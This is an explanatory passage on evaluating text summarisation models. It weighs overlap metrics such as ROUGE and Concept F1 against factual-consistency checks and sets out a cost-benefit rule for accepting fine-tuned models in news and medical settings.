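The Beyond Transcription Challenge, a competition in summarising conversations between doctors and patients, came closer to what is needed. According to *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), by one of the competing teams, the organisers split each note into atomic claims and had a language model check them against the transcript. However, the official ranking still used Concept F1, which compares the keywords and entities in a note with those in a reference.

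Health authorities ask for evidence about errors rather than a particular score. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that writes notes from consultations, advises buyers to ask suppliers how often their products make errors and omissions, with validation by users such as clinicians. It also tells buyers to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England published a third version in July 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that a 2026 NIST draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores.

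### What ROUGE and BLEU are still good for

Overlap metrics take little compute and give the same result every time. They suit narrow questions, such as whether summaries follow a house format. If a court wants every summary to begin with the facts and continue with "Held:", a rise in ROUGE-2, measured against earlier summaries, is a reasonable sign that a model has learned the pattern.

ROUGE and BLEU can also detect regressions, where an update makes a system worse at something it used to do well. After Hewapathirana and colleagues fine-tuned PRIMERA on medical reviews, it scored 39.1 ROUGE-1 on news, compared with a published 42.0 for the original model. A sudden drop on a fixed test set can also reveal empty, truncated or repetitive summaries, but a stable score does not rule out new factual errors.

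If the references are sound, overlap with them can measure coverage and may also track consistency. Across 21 submissions to the Beyond Transcription Challenge, Concept F1 correlated at 0.91 with the judge's faithfulness scores and at −0.93 with the hallucination rate. But language models both wrote the references and judged the notes, so Concept F1 and the judge's scores may share errors. The correlations also compare whole systems and may be weaker for individual notes.

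Carefully written new reference summaries may be worth the effort. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human writers' lead over five language models in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset when annotators rated newly written human summaries instead of the existing ones.

### When a gain in overlap justifies a loss of consistency

A higher ROUGE score has no value in itself. It has to stand for something that users need, such as less time spent reformatting. Let $B$ be the value of that benefit per summary, $\Delta e_k$ the number of additional errors of severity $k$ per summary, and $c_k$ the cost of one such error, including the time to find and correct it. The adapted model is worth using if:

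$$B > \sum_k c_k\, \Delta e_k$$

The sum should also include omissions. If the adapted model omits fewer important facts than the base model, the omission term is negative and counts in the adapted model's favour.

If both news models write 10 facts per summary, the fall in FActScore from 0.977 to 0.891 means 0.86 more unsupported facts per summary. An editor who checks every summary against the article and needs two minutes to correct each error then spends an extra 1.7 minutes per summary on corrections. The adapter is worthwhile only if its closer match to the house style saves the editor more time than that. This calculation assumes that the editor catches every error, which becomes less likely as the summaries become more fluent.

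The same loss is harder to justify when nobody checks the summary before use. With 10 facts per summary, the medical adapter's fall of 0.017 would mean 170 more unsupported facts in 1,000 summaries. If one in 20 of those could seriously harm a patient, the summaries would contain eight or nine more dangerous statements, which no saving in formatting would justify. For such uses, an organisation should reject an adapted model unless the test rules out a loss larger than a small margin set in advance and specialists find no increase in critical errors. A larger loss may be acceptable for summaries that only help a researcher decide which documents to open, because the researcher will read the source before relying on the information.
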